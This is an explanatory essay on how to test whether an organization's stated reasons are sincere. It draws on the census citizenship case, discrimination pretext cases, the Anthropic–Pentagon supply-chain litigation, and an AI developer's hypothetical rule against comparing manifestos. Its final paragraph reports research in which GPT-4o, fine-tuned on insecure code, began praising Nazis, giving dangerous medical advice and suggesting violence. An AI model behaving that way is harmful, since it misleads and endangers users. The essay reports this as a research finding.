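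Wilbur Ross started work on adding a citizenship question to the census about a week after he became Secretary of Commerce in early 2017. According to Roberts (2019), in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, Ross's director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department office that runs the immigration courts to request citizenship data. When that failed, he asked whether Ross could add the question without a request from another agency. Commerce staff also suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which enforces the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. The division showed no interest until Ross personally contacted the Attorney General.

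In a December 2017 letter, the Justice Department formally asked for the citizenship question. Courts need to know how many citizens of voting age live in each area to decide whether a district map weakens minority votes, and the department wrote that existing survey data were not good enough. Commerce staff and advisers had contributed heavily to the letter. The Census Bureau then offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, but the Justice Department declined.

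Ross announced his decision in March 2018 and said he was acting on the Justice Department's request. Two groups of challengers sued, one led by 18 states. The administrative record Commerce handed over made the request look routine. But in June, at the Justice Department's urging, Ross added a second memorandum, which disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers argued that documents must be missing, and the record grew by more than 12,000 pages. The trial judge also let them question officials under oath, although the Supreme Court blocked the questioning of Ross.

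### A reasonable choice with a contrived reason

The Supreme Court ruled on 27 June 2019 that Ross's choice was reasonable. The Bureau had recommended using only existing government records, which would have required it to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Also asking about citizenship on the form would reduce that number to 13.8 million, but the Bureau predicted that the question would lower the response rate of noncitizen households by 5.1 percent. Roberts held that it was Ross's job to weigh these uncertainties, and that he had done so reasonably and explained how.

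Ross lost because five justices did not believe his explanation. Roberts wrote that accepting contrived reasons would "defeat the purpose" of requiring agencies to explain their decisions. He accepted that a new Secretary may arrive with a policy in mind, ask other agencies to support it and have lawyers work out a legal basis. He also accepted that a court may not reject a stated reason just because the agency had unstated reasons too, including political ones. But voting rights enforcement was the only reason Ross had given, and it seemed contrived. Ross had said Commerce was answering another agency's request, when Commerce had gone to great lengths to obtain that request.

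Ross would have passed the Chenery rule, because he gave this reason on time and it was good enough to support the choice.

The Court sent the matter back to Commerce but did not forbid the question. In principle Ross could have decided again and given his real reason, but the form was due at the printer by the end of June. The administration gave up in July, and the 2020 census did not ask about citizenship.

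### Thomas's corkboard

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Courts usually presume that officials act in good faith, and Thomas thought the evidence showed at most a new Secretary pursuing a policy. He warned that a judge who already distrusted an administration could make such facts look like a conspiracy. He expected opponents of many other policies to bring similar challenges.

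Justice Samuel Alito thought the Census Act gave the Secretary so much discretion that courts had no standard for reviewing this choice, and so should not ask whether his stated reasons were his real ones. Roberts answered that the Act does limit the Secretary, for example by requiring him to use existing records where he can.

Thomas's objection is harder to answer. Roberts conceded that no particular step Ross took was improper, so the finding of pretext depended on how the steps fitted together, and people are often too quick to see a pattern. But on Thomas's view, an agency could escape the political accountability that Eidelson wants by giving any adequate reason on time, true or false.

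### Signs of pretext

The order of events counted against Ross, who had been working on the question for months before voting rights came up. This order alone proves little, because people often reach a sensible conclusion by instinct and can explain it only later.

Looking for a reason afterwards is more suspicious. Commerce asked one agency after another to make a request, which suggests it would have accepted any reason that worked. Even this can be innocent, since an official who sincerely wants a policy may ask colleagues whether it would help them too.

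Conduct is often better evidence than either, because people who really hold a reason tend to act on it even when nobody asks them to explain themselves. If the Justice Department had badly needed citizenship data, it would have wanted to hear the Bureau's other proposals. Its refusal to discuss them makes more sense if it was mainly doing Commerce a favor.

The explanation may also change over time. In March 2018 Ross said that the Justice Department had asked for the question. In June he added that he had first asked the department whether it would make the request. This change was a small part of the evidence against him. Courts have dealt with shifting explanations much more often in discrimination cases.

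### What a false reason proves

Employers seldom admit to discrimination, so American courts let workers prove it indirectly. The worker shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer gives its reason, and the worker tries to show that the reason is false.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a halfway house in Missouri said it had fired Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, for breaking its rules. The trial judge did not believe this, but he thought the real motive might have been a personal grudge rather than race. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a false explanation allows a finding of discrimination but does not require one.

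In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), Roger Reeves was 57 and had worked at the company for 40 years when it fired him, saying he had kept bad attendance records. He produced evidence that his records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had fired him because of his age. An appeals court overturned the verdict for lack of further proof, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Under the ruling, a jury that finds an employer's explanation false may infer that the employer is hiding something, and the facts that first raised suspicion of discrimination may be enough for the jury to conclude that discrimination was the real reason.

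A case about jury selection gives a good example of a stated reason that changed. Before a Georgia murder trial in 1987, prosecutors removed all four Black people who remained in the jury pool. The prosecutor said his only concern about one of them, Eddie Hood, was that Hood had a son about the defendant's age. At a later hearing he said the "bottom line" was Hood's church. Years later the defendant, Timothy Foster, used a state open-records law to get the prosecutors' notes, in which someone had highlighted the Black jurors' names in green. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled 7–1 that the prosecutors had removed Hood and another juror because of their race. It relied on both the changing explanations and the notes.

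In these three cases the false reason mattered because it might conceal an illegal one. The census case didn't depend on that, since the trial judge found that discrimination had not been proved and that Ross's real reasons were unknown. A similar finding did not entitle Hicks to win, but Ross lost, because an agency must explain its decisions honestly, while a private employer can usually dismiss someone without explanation. An AI developer is much more like the employer in this respect. A customer who proves that a developer's stated reason for a value rule was false has good reason to distrust the company, but has not yet shown that it did anything unlawful.

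### The Pentagon's reasons for penalizing Anthropic

In 2026 a judge looked for the same signs in a case where the government had to explain its treatment of an AI developer.

Since March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used versions of Claude built for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

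On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He said he would designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on the 26th.

| Date | What happened |
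|---|---|
| Friday 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| A little over an hour later | Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it |
| Monday 2 March | Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk |
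| Tuesday 3 March | Hegseth formally made the designation |
| Wednesday 4 March | Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement |

The designation relied on a statute about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert national security systems. Anthropic sued, and on 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in its favor (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its authority under the statute.

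### Late reasons and insincere ones

Michael's memorandum contained the government's entire rationale, but he wrote it after the President's order and Hegseth's post, so it was an after-the-fact reason for both, whether or not he sincerely believed it. He did write it one day before the formal designation. The government argued that Hegseth's post had only started the process and that the designation was the real decision. If so, the memorandum meets the Chenery rule's requirement of a timely reason, and only its sincerity and quality remain in question. Lin called the point close and did not decide it, because she found the designation unlawful either way.

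Lin did treat the timing as evidence of pretext. The government cited *Biden v. Texas*, a case about the program that returned migrants to Mexico, to show that an official may prefer an outcome before formally deciding. Lin replied that the agency in that case had taken six weeks to reconsider, whereas Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Apart from a contractor's preliminary report, every document offered to support the designation dated from 2 or 3 March or from the lawsuit.

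Two of the government's arguments in the lawsuit came too late, whether or not it believed them. One relied on an internal message in which Amodei harshly criticized the department. But the government's own index dated the article that published the message to 4 March, and nothing suggested that Hegseth had known of it on 3 March, so it could hardly have been one of his reasons. The other argument was that ordinary purchasing rules could not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. Officials may well have had that worry on 3 March, but Michael had not mentioned it.

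The evidence against the government's sincerity was stronger. A department that seriously feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to declare the company's product essential and compel delivery a few days earlier. Its negotiator also would not have described a deal as very close the day after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. Lin found no evidence explaining why the government would want to work with a suspected saboteur.

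The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he left this out and discussed only the danger in new versions of the model. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach a model once the department has deployed it, and eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". People can honestly correct a misunderstanding of technology, but Michael had presented interference during operations as the main danger, and the government kept defending the same penalty after that reason was gone.

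The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and regulations required a risk assessment by the department's intelligence under secretary, not by Michael. The government argued that failing to meet these requirements was harmless because Hegseth had firmly made up his mind. But the more convincing that argument is, the easier it is to believe that the memorandum did not influence him.

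Lin could identify the real reason, which the trial judge in the census case had left unknown. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one thing that raised the risk. The free speech claim required proof that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, but it did not have to be the only one.

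### Anthropic's own reasons

The lawsuit also made public some of a developer's own reasons, with dates. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails about the two limits from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On 15 January he explained that the company's proposals were based on its understanding of how its models behave, including how they fail.

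A usage limit restricts what the customer may do, so it is not quite a value rule for the model, but the same questions apply to it. The emails give contemporaneous reasons for refusing the department's new terms, but not for adopting the limits, which had been in the department's terms from the start.

The emails also don't prove that Amodei was sincere, since he was writing to the other side in a negotiation. Anthropic's conduct fits what he wrote fairly well. It gave up the restrictions it cared about less, kept the two it had explained, and repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers. But the company also maintained that dropping the limits would contradict its deeply held values. This reason is separate from reliability and could still apply if Claude became reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Having two reasons is not pretext, but it makes it harder to say what would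 change the company's mind.

### The government's defense, and a second court

The government's best argument was that it had acted on Anthropic's refusal, not its speech. Amodei had written about AI safety for years without penalty, and the department acted only after the company turned down a contract term. The department also kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements, which would be odd if those statements had prompted its action. The government maintained that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private.

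Lin answered that similar limits had been in force for two years, and that during that time the department had granted the company a high security clearance and praised its work. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. She thought the government had pursued a deal and a public punishment at the same time.

Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for a policy institute that had sided with the government, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. That is a serious reason to choose another supplier, and Lin said the department was free to do so. It does much less to explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department, as Hegseth's post required. The government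 conceded that no statute authorized that requirement.

The government also asked the judge to defer to its expertise in national security. The strongest precedent for such deference is *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The Court considered President Trump's earlier statements about Muslims, which the challengers had cited, but asked only whether the policy could reasonably be understood as serving some purpose other than hostility to Muslims. This test comes close to ignoring sincerity, because a policy passes if an honest official might have adopted it.

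Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but would not uphold a reason that the government's own conduct contradicted. The two rulings are closer than they look. *Hawaii* concerned the admission of foreigners, where judges defer more than in almost any other area, and several agencies had reviewed the matter before the President acted. Lin's case involved an American company, Anthropic, and the government wrote its assessment of the risk after announcing the penalty.

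Deference did help the government in a second lawsuit. Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a different statute, and challenges under that statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that in April the court refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1.

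The second statute is broader. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, it covers the risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that manipulation does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted that as manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment. Lin had treated the abandonment of that claim as a sign of pretext. The D.C. Circuit still found enough support for the designation in the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates.

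MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, on free speech, the majority concluded the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress was concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

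The two courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. Under the narrower one, the government had to portray Anthropic as a possible saboteur, which was inconsistent with the government's own behavior. Under the broader one, it could rely on the contract dispute, which was real. But the difference between the statutes doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, because retaliation depends on the government's motive and both courts were looking at largely the same events.

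The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the second designation in force even though Anthropic won in California. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic accused the majority of ignoring "straightforward evidence" of retaliation. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary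 order of March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Looking for pretext behind the manifesto rule

Suppose a customer suspects that the developer adopted the manifesto rule to please the governing party. The team's note of 3 March gives misquotation as the reason, so the team did not add that reason later. The company agrees to let an auditor read its internal messages.

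| Sign | What the auditor might find | Innocent explanation | What would help her decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision came first | On 26 February a manager wrote, "Party comparisons stop next week" | Staff had already complained to him about misquotations | Complaints or test results from before 26 February |
| Someone went looking for a reason | He asked the testing team for "anything we can use against comparisons" | He phrased a sensible request badly | Whether he would have dropped the rule if the tests had gone well |
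| Conduct doesn't fit the reason | The model still quotes from any single manifesto on request | It makes more mistakes when it handles two at once | Error rates for both tasks |
| The explanation changed | The company said "accuracy" on 22 April and "legal risk" on 6 May | A new critic had raised a new point | Whether the company still stands by accuracy |

The customer can investigate the last two signs without the auditor. She can ask the model to quote one manifesto, or to compare two companies' annual reports, and see whether the developer takes any care over misquotation there. She can also save the company's public statements and read them in order. She needs the auditor for the first two signs, because the evidence is in private messages.

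The auditor has to decide how much good faith to presume. Judges are reluctant to probe officials' motives partly because doing so intrudes on another branch of government. That concern doesn't arise with a private company, but Thomas's warning still applies, because a developer's staff write thousands of messages a week and a few will always look bad next to a controversial rule. It would be sensible for the auditor to look for conduct that contradicts the stated reason before calling that reason a pretext, rather than rely on suspicious timing alone.

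If she finds all four signs and the innocent explanations fail, she can report that accuracy was not the reason, but not that an executive was afraid of the governing party. As with Hicks's employer, the true motive may have been something else, such as a wish to stop answering complaints from every party's press office. To show a political motive, she would need something more direct, such as a message from the executive or evidence that nobody minded the comparisons until one embarrassed the government.

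The rule may still be a good one, as the Court thought Ross's choice could be. The company can adopt it again and state its real reason. If that reason is that it doesn't want to offend the governing party, American law generally lets a private company act on it, but the customer may then prefer to use another company's model for her voter guide.

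## Mixed motives and the intent of a group

Companies often have several reasons for a decision, and several people often make it together. Either fact can make it hard to tell whether a stated reason was sincere. The auditor assumed, in looking for the real reason behind the manifesto rule, that there was one reason and that a particular person had it.

### How much a motive matters

Suppose comparing two long manifestos uses a lot of computing time, so the manifesto rule also saves the developer money. The developer mentions only accuracy.

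Each motive may have played a larger or smaller part in the company's decision. It was the sole motive if there was no other, and the dominant motive if it counted for more than any other. It was a but-for motive if the company would have decided differently without it. It was a contributing motive if it counted in favor of the decision, whether or not it changed the result.

Suppose the team gives each reason for a restriction a score and adopts the restriction if the total reaches 10. Real motives are not this tidy, but the scores make the differences between the categories easier to see.

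| | Accuracy | Savings | But-for motive | Score once the model quotes correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy was enough | 12 | 4 | Accuracy | 4, so the rule goes |
| The team needed both | 7 | 4 | Both | 4, so the rule goes |
| Either was enough | 12 | 11 | Neither | 11, so the rule stays |
| Savings were enough | 4 | 12 | Savings | 12, so the rule stays |

If the team would have adopted the rule only when it had both motives, savings were a but-for motive, though not the dominant one. If either motive was enough, accuracy was not a but-for motive even though it was dominant, because the team would have adopted the same rule for the savings alone.

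### The teacher who called a radio station

Courts have to deal with mixed motives when the law forbids one of them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977) concerned Doyle, an Ohio teacher without tenure. He had quarreled with a colleague, argued with cafeteria staff, sworn at students and made an obscene gesture to two girls. In February 1971 he told a radio station about the principal's memorandum on how teachers should dress. About a month later the superintendent recommended that the school board not rehire him, and the board agreed. When Doyle asked for the reasons, the superintendent wrote that he lacked tact and gave two examples, the radio call and the obscene gesture.

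The trial judge held that the First Amendment protected the call. Because the call had played a "substantial part" in the decision, he ordered the board to rehire Doyle and compensate him. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, objected that this approach could leave Doyle better off than if he had never made the call. A teacher with a poor record could save his job by saying something controversial shortly before the board reviewed his record.

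Rehnquist set out a two-step test. The employee must first prove that his protected speech was a "motivating factor" in the decision. If he succeeds, the employer must prove that it would probably have made the same decision anyway. The Court sent the case back because it could not tell how the lower courts would have decided the second step.

Under *Mt. Healthy*, the employer has to show that it would have made the same decision anyway, not just that it could have. The board could lawfully have let Doyle go for no reason at all, so having a good reason did not prove that it would have done so. The test is still more generous to the employer than the *Chenery* rule, because it only tries to put the employee where he would have been if the employer had ignored his speech.

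### Whether half of the truth is a lie

No general law forbids a developer from saving money, so the manifesto rule doesn't raise Doyle's legal question. The customer with the voter guide simply wants to know whether the company told her the truth.

"We did this because the model misquotes manifestos" is true if concern about accuracy was enough to motivate the decision, if the team needed both motives, or if either alone was enough. Accuracy is still a real reason even if the company also had a commercial motive it didn't state. Roberts took a similar view in the census case, accepting that an agency may have reasons it doesn't mention. Verdict (2019), a legal commentary site, went further and argued that officials' motives invariably mix politics with legally relevant considerations, so courts should rarely look for the "real" one. The company's statement becomes hard to defend only if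 savings were enough and accuracy added little, in which case "The aim was accuracy" would be close to a pretext.

A true statement can still mislead if either motive alone was enough to justify the rule. If the customer proves that the model now quotes manifestos correctly, the company will keep the rule because it still saves money. She had reasonably but wrongly inferred from the explanation that such proof would change the company's mind.

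The *Mt. Healthy* test would not reveal this. Even if the law forbade the developer to consider savings, the developer would win, because accuracy alone would have led it to adopt the rule. The customer needs to know instead whether the *unstated* motive alone would have been enough. It seems reasonable that a company needn't list every motive but should mention any that would keep the rule in place after the stated reason had gone. It could write "the rule also reduces our costs" without publishing the figures.

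Omitting a commercial motive is worse when the stated reason is safety, because customers who would argue about a cost-cutting measure tend to accept a restriction they think protects people. For example, a developer might stop its model from helping users build rival models and mention only the danger of misuse. The safety worry may be genuine, but readers would judge the restriction differently if they knew it also protected the developer's sales.

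### Evidence of a hidden motive

The U.S. Supreme Court decided another case on mixed motives, *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp*, the same day. A nonprofit developer wanted to build low-cost, racially integrated housing in a village near Chicago, on land reserved for single-family homes. The village refused to rezone the land, and the challengers blamed racial prejudice.

Justice Lewis Powell wrote that public bodies with many interests to balance rarely act from a single motive, or even a "dominant" one. The challengers therefore had to prove only that race was a motivating factor. If they had proved that, the village could have tried to show, as in Doyle's case, that it would have refused anyway.

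Powell listed the kinds of evidence that might reveal such a motive. A court can look at whom the decision hurts, the history behind it, and the events that led up to it. It can ask whether the body departed from its usual procedure or criteria. It can also read minutes, reports and members' statements from the time.

The challengers lost on nearly every point. Minorities made up 18 percent of the area's population and 40 percent of the income groups that could have lived in the new housing, so the refusal arguably hurt them more. But the village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959. It had followed its normal procedure and held two extra hearings, partly to help the developer. According to the minutes, members had talked almost entirely about zoning. Oddly, nobody had asked the village's planner for his opinion, but the challengers never proved what role he usually played.

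Someone who suspects that cost motivated the manifesto rule could use much the same list. She could check whether the rule followed bad test results or a large computing bill. Cost is the better explanation if the model also declines to compare long novels, which it quotes well, but looks less likely if the model still compares company reports of the same length.

### The case against group intent

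All this assumes that a group can have a motive. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle denied this in his 1992 article "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'". *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) sets out Shepsle's two main arguments.

One is that a majority may have no consistent preference. Suppose the developer gives the decision on manifestos to a committee of three, whose members rank the options like this.

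| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Decline to compare | Compare with a warning | Compare freely |
| Bill | Compare with a warning | Compare freely | Decline to compare |
| Carol | Compare freely | Decline to compare | Compare with a warning |

Ann and Carol prefer declining to a warning, Ann and Bill prefer a warning to comparing freely, and Bill and Carol prefer comparing freely to declining. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so the order of voting determines the result. If the chair begins with the warning against free comparison, the warning wins and then loses to declining. If she begins with declining against the warning, declining wins and then loses to free comparison. The manifesto rule could be a result of the voting order, and it would be odd to call it the will of the committee.

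Shepsle also argues that people who vote the same way may each have a different reason, in which case a legislature has many intents rather than one.

Some critics reply that real legislatures cycle among alternatives far less often than the theory predicts. Doerfler objects instead that a group can share an intention without anyone adding up its members' attitudes. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit because its general counsel does, even if other people there have never heard of the case, since they have agreed to leave legal strategy to her. Members of Congress have made no such arrangement about the purpose of a law. Doerfler therefore agrees with Shepsle about Congress, which he thinks rarely intends more than to enact the text, but not about companies.

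His argument helps a good deal with developers, because they do delegate. If the company has left value rules to Ann, Bill and Carol, their reasons are its reasons, and the other employees' views don't matter. But we still have to be able to say what the reasons of three people are.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose now that the committee has agreed to adopt the rule only if the answer to two questions is yes.

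| | Does the model misquote manifestos too often? | Would a warning be inadequate? | Adopt the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 2–1 |

Bill thinks a warning would do, and Carol thinks there are too few errors to worry about. Nobody has made a mistake, yet the committee as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

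Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls this the discursive dilemma. The group can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, but then it adopts a rule that two of its three members oppose. If it votes on the conclusion instead, it contradicts its own findings on the premises. In one of Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay raise to buy protection against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the protection would work and whether they could bear the loss of pay. Each employee answers no to a different question, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though a majority answers yes to every question.

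Pettit thinks that a group with a purpose will sooner or later run into this problem even if it never votes on premises, because its past decisions become premises for new ones. If the committee decided in January that an error rate above 10 percent was too high, and in February accepted tests showing 31 errors in 200 quotations, it has in effect answered the first question before anyone proposes the rule. A group that wants to be consistent must therefore sometimes overrule what its members now think. Pettit, who has developed a general version of this result with Christian List, concludes that such a group has a mind of its own. He means only that nobody can infer the group's judgments from those of its members, and he doesn't claim that the group is conscious.

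One can accept the arithmetic without accepting that the group has a mind of its own. If Carol knows that the votes on the premises will decide the matter, she can defeat the rule by voting no on both, whatever she believes about warnings. The committee's "judgment" would then reflect her tactics. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* offers some evidence against Pettit from real decisions. It examined the reasons that the U.S. Supreme Court gives in its opinions. If the Court had a mind of its own, a stated premise that only a minority of justices supported should carry as much weight in later cases as a rationale that a majority supported. The study found no such gap between the attitudes of the Court and those of its members. It tested only how one court's reasons fare as precedents, so it is weaker evidence about a company committee, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on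 the idea of a group mind.

Fortunately, a company can describe what happened without settling the philosophy.

In another version, all three members vote for the rule. Ann is worried about misquotation, Bill about a lawsuit from a party, and Carol about computing costs. If the model quoted perfectly, Ann would change her vote, but the rule would still pass 2–1. It would also pass 2–1 if only Bill's worry or only Carol's were removed. So none of the three worries is a but-for reason for the committee's decision, although each is decisive for the member who holds it.

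| What the committee did | A truthful statement | An untruthful one |
|---|---|---|
| Voted on the premises and adopted the rule | "We found that the model misquotes manifestos too often and that a warning wouldn't be enough. Under our procedure, that settled it." | "Most of us wanted this rule." |
| Voted on the conclusion and rejected the rule | "Two of us opposed it, one because errors are rare and one because a warning would do." | "We rejected it because the model quotes accurately." |
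| Adopted the rule unanimously for three different reasons | "We all supported it, for different reasons: misquotation, legal risk and cost." | "The aim was accuracy." |

In the unanimous case, the company would be wrong to say "The aim was accuracy", even though Ann could honestly say it about herself, because the company would be presenting one member's reason as everyone's.

### What a company knows and what it intends

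American courts have had to decide whose state of mind counts as a company's, and they treat knowledge differently from intent.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the reports that the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting duty and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. A federal appeals court approved this instruction. But the bank was guilty only if it had also broken the law willfully, and combined knowledge alone could not prove that. The jury had to find that an employee had deliberately failed to report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations.

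When investors claim that a company lied to them, courts usually examine the intent of particular people. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over what it says and whether to issue it, so helping to draft it is not enough. In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), investors sued over claims about how much protection a brand of surgical gown offered, alleging that some employees knew the gowns had failed tests. A federal appeals court rejected the proposed complaint because nothing in it connected those employees with the statements. Some other courts also consider the intent of people who approved a statement or supplied information for it.

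The distinction makes sense for value rules too, because we can combine what different people know in a way that we can't combine their reasons. If the testing team knows about the 31 errors and the finance team knows about the savings, it is fair to say that the company knew both facts on 3 March. But that doesn't mean the company adopted the rule to save money. If nobody told Ann, Bill or Carol about the savings, they can't have acted on them.

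### Reasons that the decision-makers adopted

A workable standard for developers could be that an organization's reasons are those its decision-makers were given and adopted. If Ann, Bill and Carol receive a paper that recommends the manifesto rule because of misquotation, and they approve it as written, the organization's reason is misquotation. If they also want to rely on cost, they have to add it to the paper.

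This standard avoids most of the problems of attributing intent to a group because it looks at what the members jointly did rather than their private thoughts. It also relies on evidence that outsiders can realistically get. In *Arlington Heights*, the trial judge let the challengers ask board members about the information and materials they had in front of them, but not about what had motivated their votes. The U.S. Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with that limit in the circumstances.

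Doyle's case shows where the adopted-reasons standard is stricter than ordinary practice. The trial judge inferred the board's motives from a letter that the superintendent had written after the vote in response to Doyle's request for reasons. Rehnquist did not discuss whether the board members had seen those reasons when they accepted the superintendent's recommendation. Under the adopted-reasons standard, the letter alone would show only why the superintendent wanted Doyle to go, and someone would still have to find out what he told the board.

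It also gives a definite answer in the awkward unanimous case. If the paper mentioned only misquotation, and Bill and Carol approved it without adding their own reasons, the company has committed itself to misquotation as its only reason. Once the model quotes correctly, the company can't cite lawsuits or costs instead unless it makes a new decision. Bill and Carol may feel that this misrepresents them, but they had the chance to say so when they approved the paper.

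However, the reason the company is answerable for under this standard may not be the reason its members acted on. Bill and Carol would have voted for the rule whatever the paper's claims about accuracy. To tell whether the company was sincere, an auditor still has to look at its conduct, such as whether the committee reopens the question when the error rate falls.

The most serious gap is that the standard can miss a private instruction. Suppose the company's owner calls Bill and Carol on 1 March and tells them to stop the comparisons before the governing party's conference. Two days later they approve a careful paper about misquotation. The standard then gives the wrong answer even though every document is in order. *Verdict* made the same point about government, where the President or his advisers may actually be responsible for a decision that a cabinet secretary signs.

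One can repair the standard by treating anyone the members would in practice obey as having authority to decide. The owner then belongs to the group, and his telephone call is one of the reasons he put before it. This is the right result, but the standard loses some of its appeal, because an outsider can look up who sits on a committee much more easily than she can find out whom its members are afraid to refuse. She would at least need to ask each member whether anyone with power over them had told them how to vote.

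The person who writes a proposal can also shape the result without instructing anybody. If the finance director wants the savings and has a colleague draft a proposal that mentions only misquotation, the committee may adopt it in good faith. Misquotation is then the committee's honest reason, and the company can fairly give it as its own. But if a customer asks where the proposal came from, the company should tell her that too.

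## Behavior that no one decided on

Training sometimes gives a model behavior that nobody proposed or expected, so nobody can have had a reason for it in advance. But people still chose the training examples, the rewards and the release date, and they may have had good or bad reasons for those choices.

### Four ways to get the same refusal

Suppose customers find that the model refuses to compare manifestos, and they don't know why. The refusals could have arisen in any of these ways.

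| What happened | What someone decided | What their reason can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Specified: the team wrote the manifesto rule and trained the model to follow it | To have the rule | The refusals themselves |
| Foreseen side effect: the team penalized misquotation heavily and expected the model to avoid some comparisons as a result | To use the penalty despite that cost | The penalty, and why it was worth the cost |
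| Unforeseen result: the team rewarded caution about medical questions, and the model became cautious about politics too | To reward medical caution | Only the medical reward |
| Discovered and kept: the medical reward caused the refusals, and the head of the team noticed them on 10 March but left them alone | To keep the refusals, if she considered the matter | Keeping them from 10 March onward |

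The team that penalized misquotation expected the refusals and went ahead, so it can't disown them by saying it only wanted accuracy. It should be able to explain why fewer misquotations were worth the lost comparisons. The team that rewarded medical caution never considered manifestos. If the company later says it wanted the model to stay out of politics, it is giving a reason for a decision it never made.

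Developers sometimes release a model without fully knowing how its behavior has changed. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer. OpenAI added that it would have liked to describe exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. Users' preference was a reason to release the new version, but it could hardly have been a reason for each difference OpenAI could not describe.

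### How far training can miss its aim

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user wanted help with a program and the assistant supplied code with security holes. The user had not asked for the holes, and the assistant did not warn about them. The resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

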